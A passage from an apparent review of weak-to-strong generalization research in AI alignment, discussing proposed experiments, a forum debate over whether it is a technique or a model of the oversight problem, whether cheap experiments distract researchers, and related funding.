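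They also proposed two experiments. The first would train two models from scratch, a weak supervisor on correct labels and then a much larger model on the supervisor's predictions, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. The second would test whether a model could carry a general concept, such as truth, from one subject to another. Guo and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-100 come close to the first, if their students started from random weights. The second is closer to what Clymer and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues tested in 2023, outside the weak-to-strong design.

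The person who started the Alignment Forum discussion *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique* argued that the design is a model of the oversight problem, meant to help people develop oversight methods, and that listing it as a method is a category mistake. One reply mostly agreed but held that the end goal should still be to use humans as the weak teacher. On that view, a higher PGR between two small models matters only if the method that produced it later works with a human supervisor.

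### Whether cheap experiments help or distract

Many groups may have been able to study the same phenomenon from different angles because the experiments take few resources. In his talk, Burns called for this kind of work, including better methods, better analogies to the future problem, and a scientific understanding of when and why the methods work. The survey *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) similarly calls OpenAI's study "still very preliminary" and the direction wide open.

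The table partly supports this reading. Jeon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested the design under conditions where it fails, and Goel and colleagues investigated why it works better on some tasks than others. A single expensive experiment could not have covered images, molecules, simulated household robots and human preferences.

The other reading is that low costs pull researchers towards whatever is easiest to finish and publish. None of the sources directly criticises the follow-up papers for this, but Wen and colleagues write that there are too few alignment researchers, so an hour spent on a well-specified problem is an hour taken from vaguer and riskier ones that need human judgement more. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision for its agents because the problem has a single, objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

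The problem suits research groups with deadlines for the same reason it suits software agents, which is that a new loss function gets a score that can be compared directly with a baseline. A study of whether people can supervise a model in this way takes months and may end in an ambiguous result. The gaps in the table are consistent with a preference for quicker, clearer results, since what is missing is human supervisors, wide ranges of model size and careful reruns of other groups' methods.

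It is harder to say whether the pull has done much harm. The *Shallow Review* puts the whole effort at between 2 and 20 full-time researchers, which is small next to the rest of machine learning even at the upper end. Many of the theorists would probably not have run human studies instead. OpenAI also aimed its grants at people new to alignment, whose work on a design that takes few resources adds to the field's total and doesn't necessarily take anyone away from harder problems. The strongest worry is about researchers who already work on oversight, and nobody has measured how they would otherwise have spent their time.

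Automated search lets agents try out ideas easily, so one more hand-made method for a single pair of small models is less useful than it was in 2024. Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move from producing ideas to evaluating them. It also gives a reason to keep working on the well-defined version of the problem. If a weak-to-strong method worked across many subjects, researchers could use it to train agents to judge research that has no clear score. That depends on methods transferring, which the one test on a production model failed to show.

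Some funders have paid for versions that are harder to run. The *Grantmaking* page of FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, lists an award to Nicholas Tomlin of the University of California, Berkeley, from a $12 million fund provided by Open Philanthropy. His project uses weak-to-strong generalization to explain the decisions of superhuman systems in games such as chess and Go. The strong model in these games is better than any person, so the project doesn't have to simulate the gap in ability.
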